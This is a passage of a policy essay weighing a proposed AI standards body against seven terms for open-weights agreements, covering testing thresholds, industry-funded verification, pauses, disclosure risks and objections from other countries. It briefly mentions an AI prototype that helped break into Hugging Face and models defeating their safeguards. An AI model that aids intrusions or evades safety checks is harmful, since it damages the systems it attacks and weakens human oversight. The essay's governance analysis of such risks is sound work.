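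The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July is a good test because he tried to accommodate open developers. It also won over some people who distrust regulation. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), even David Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The table compares the seven terms with the plan Hassabis laid out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

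| Term | What Hassabis proposes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duties only at the frontier | Only models that pass certain benchmarks need testing, and others are exempt | A limit on how far the body may lower the bar |
| Open membership | Any organization can qualify by building such a model, and the board includes open-source representatives | A guaranteed share of the votes |
| Outside verifier | The body tests models with government laboratories and eventually writes its own secret tests | Funding that doesn't come mostly from industry |
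| Published reasons | Labs publish technical details about their models | A duty on the body to explain its decisions |
| End date | The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter | An end date for a slowdown |
| Limits on members' power | The body can coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs | Firm rules for models that labs use only internally |
| Access for researchers | Outside auditors help with the tests | Access for researchers with no role in the testing |

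The plan does best on the first two terms. It is weaker on verification because it copies FINRA's industry funding. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement there thought its fines were too low, and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to put a public warning label on high-risk brokerages. In the first year it labeled none, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. An AI body could be just as lenient with the labs that paid for it. Fees set by law would reduce that danger, because no lab could withhold them after a bad result.

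Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood why Hassabis wanted to start with voluntary tests. But he asked for a clear plan to make them mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Supporters of open weights might welcome the audits but worry about the mandate, because a compulsory test could keep an open model out of the United States.

Hassabis's tests have a serious gap because they apply only to models that a lab plans to release. They would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. A lab could also keep its best model private and use it to pull ahead of competitors. Concern about concentrated power and ordinary concern about safety are both reasons to inspect such models, so supporters of open weights and their critics could easily agree to add these inspections.

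### Terms that would make the agreement less safe

Some of the seven terms could weaken the protection an agreement is meant to provide. Limiting duties to frontier models, for example, could exempt later models that are just as dangerous. Suppose the body tests every model within three months of the best one, and open models trail by six months. In January a leading lab's model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability, and the body tests it. In July an open model reaches the same level. By then the best models are six months ahead, so the open model is exempt from testing even though anyone can download it.

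Hassabis wants to update the thresholds regularly as models improve, which could produce this result. That would defeat part of his purpose, because he told Axios that open models might have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear abilities within 18 months. The body could avoid this by keeping a threshold for each dangerous ability, however old. More developers would then need to have their models tested as small models improved, so supporters of open weights would have to accept duties that depend on whether a model has dangerous abilities rather than on whether it is at the frontier.

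A fixed end date can also cause trouble. The labs might resume before anyone had found a way to control the models, and a reckless member could spend the pause preparing to race. Letting the governing body extend the pause after publishing new evidence would be safer, as long as the member labs couldn't extend it by themselves.

Publishing the reasons for a decision can help attackers if those reasons describe how a model defeated its safeguards. The Seoul commitments already make an exception for information that would increase risk. A body could publish which danger a model posed and how the body reached its decision, but show the details only to vetted reviewers and the developer. Giving researchers access to a model carries a similar risk, because somebody could steal any additional copy of its weights. Letting researchers work on the lab's own computers would reduce the risk, but the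 lab would then need rules against watching or obstructing its critics.

Open membership is harmless if members only exchange warnings. But if extending a pause requires every member's consent, one new member could block a necessary extension. A majority vote would prevent that. An outside verifier and limits on members' power would make an agreement safer as well as fairer, so labs that resist them should have to explain why.

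### Objections that would remain

Even an agreement with all seven terms would not satisfy everyone. People who believe that users have a right to run and change any model would still reject a ban on publishing one, unless the ban's defenders could justify an exception for that model. People who want to protect a right to build AI would also reject a cap on training.

Others would worry about what happens when the institution fails. A legislature can extend an end date, and a president can replace an inspector. Terms that a captured government could change would do little to reassure someone who wants open weights as insurance against such events. An agreement could partly meet this concern by letting members publish older models that had passed a safety test, so that people would always have a model to fall back on, though it couldn't guarantee one as good as those the labs kept.

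People outside the United States also object that the body Hassabis proposes would begin under American oversight, although he expects other countries to join in shared standards eventually. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that foreign developers' only stated reason to submit is access to the American market, and that China has called for an organization open to all countries. A Brazilian hospital that runs a Chinese open model would have no vote on decisions in Washington that could affect which models it got next. The plan also would not cover a government that built a model for its own military, as Kahn notes, so foreigners could fairly ask why they should give up open models while the most dangerous users were exempt.

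The agreement would also leave the ownership of chips unchanged. It could require the companies with the largest data centers to share some computing power with universities and public institutions, but that would demand much more of them than allowing inspections.

Finally, some people think that spreading powerful models makes everyone safer because defenders can use them to repair software sooner. They would see a delay as dangerous even if the members had voted for it fairly. Evidence that attackers were gaining more from open models than defenders were could change their minds.
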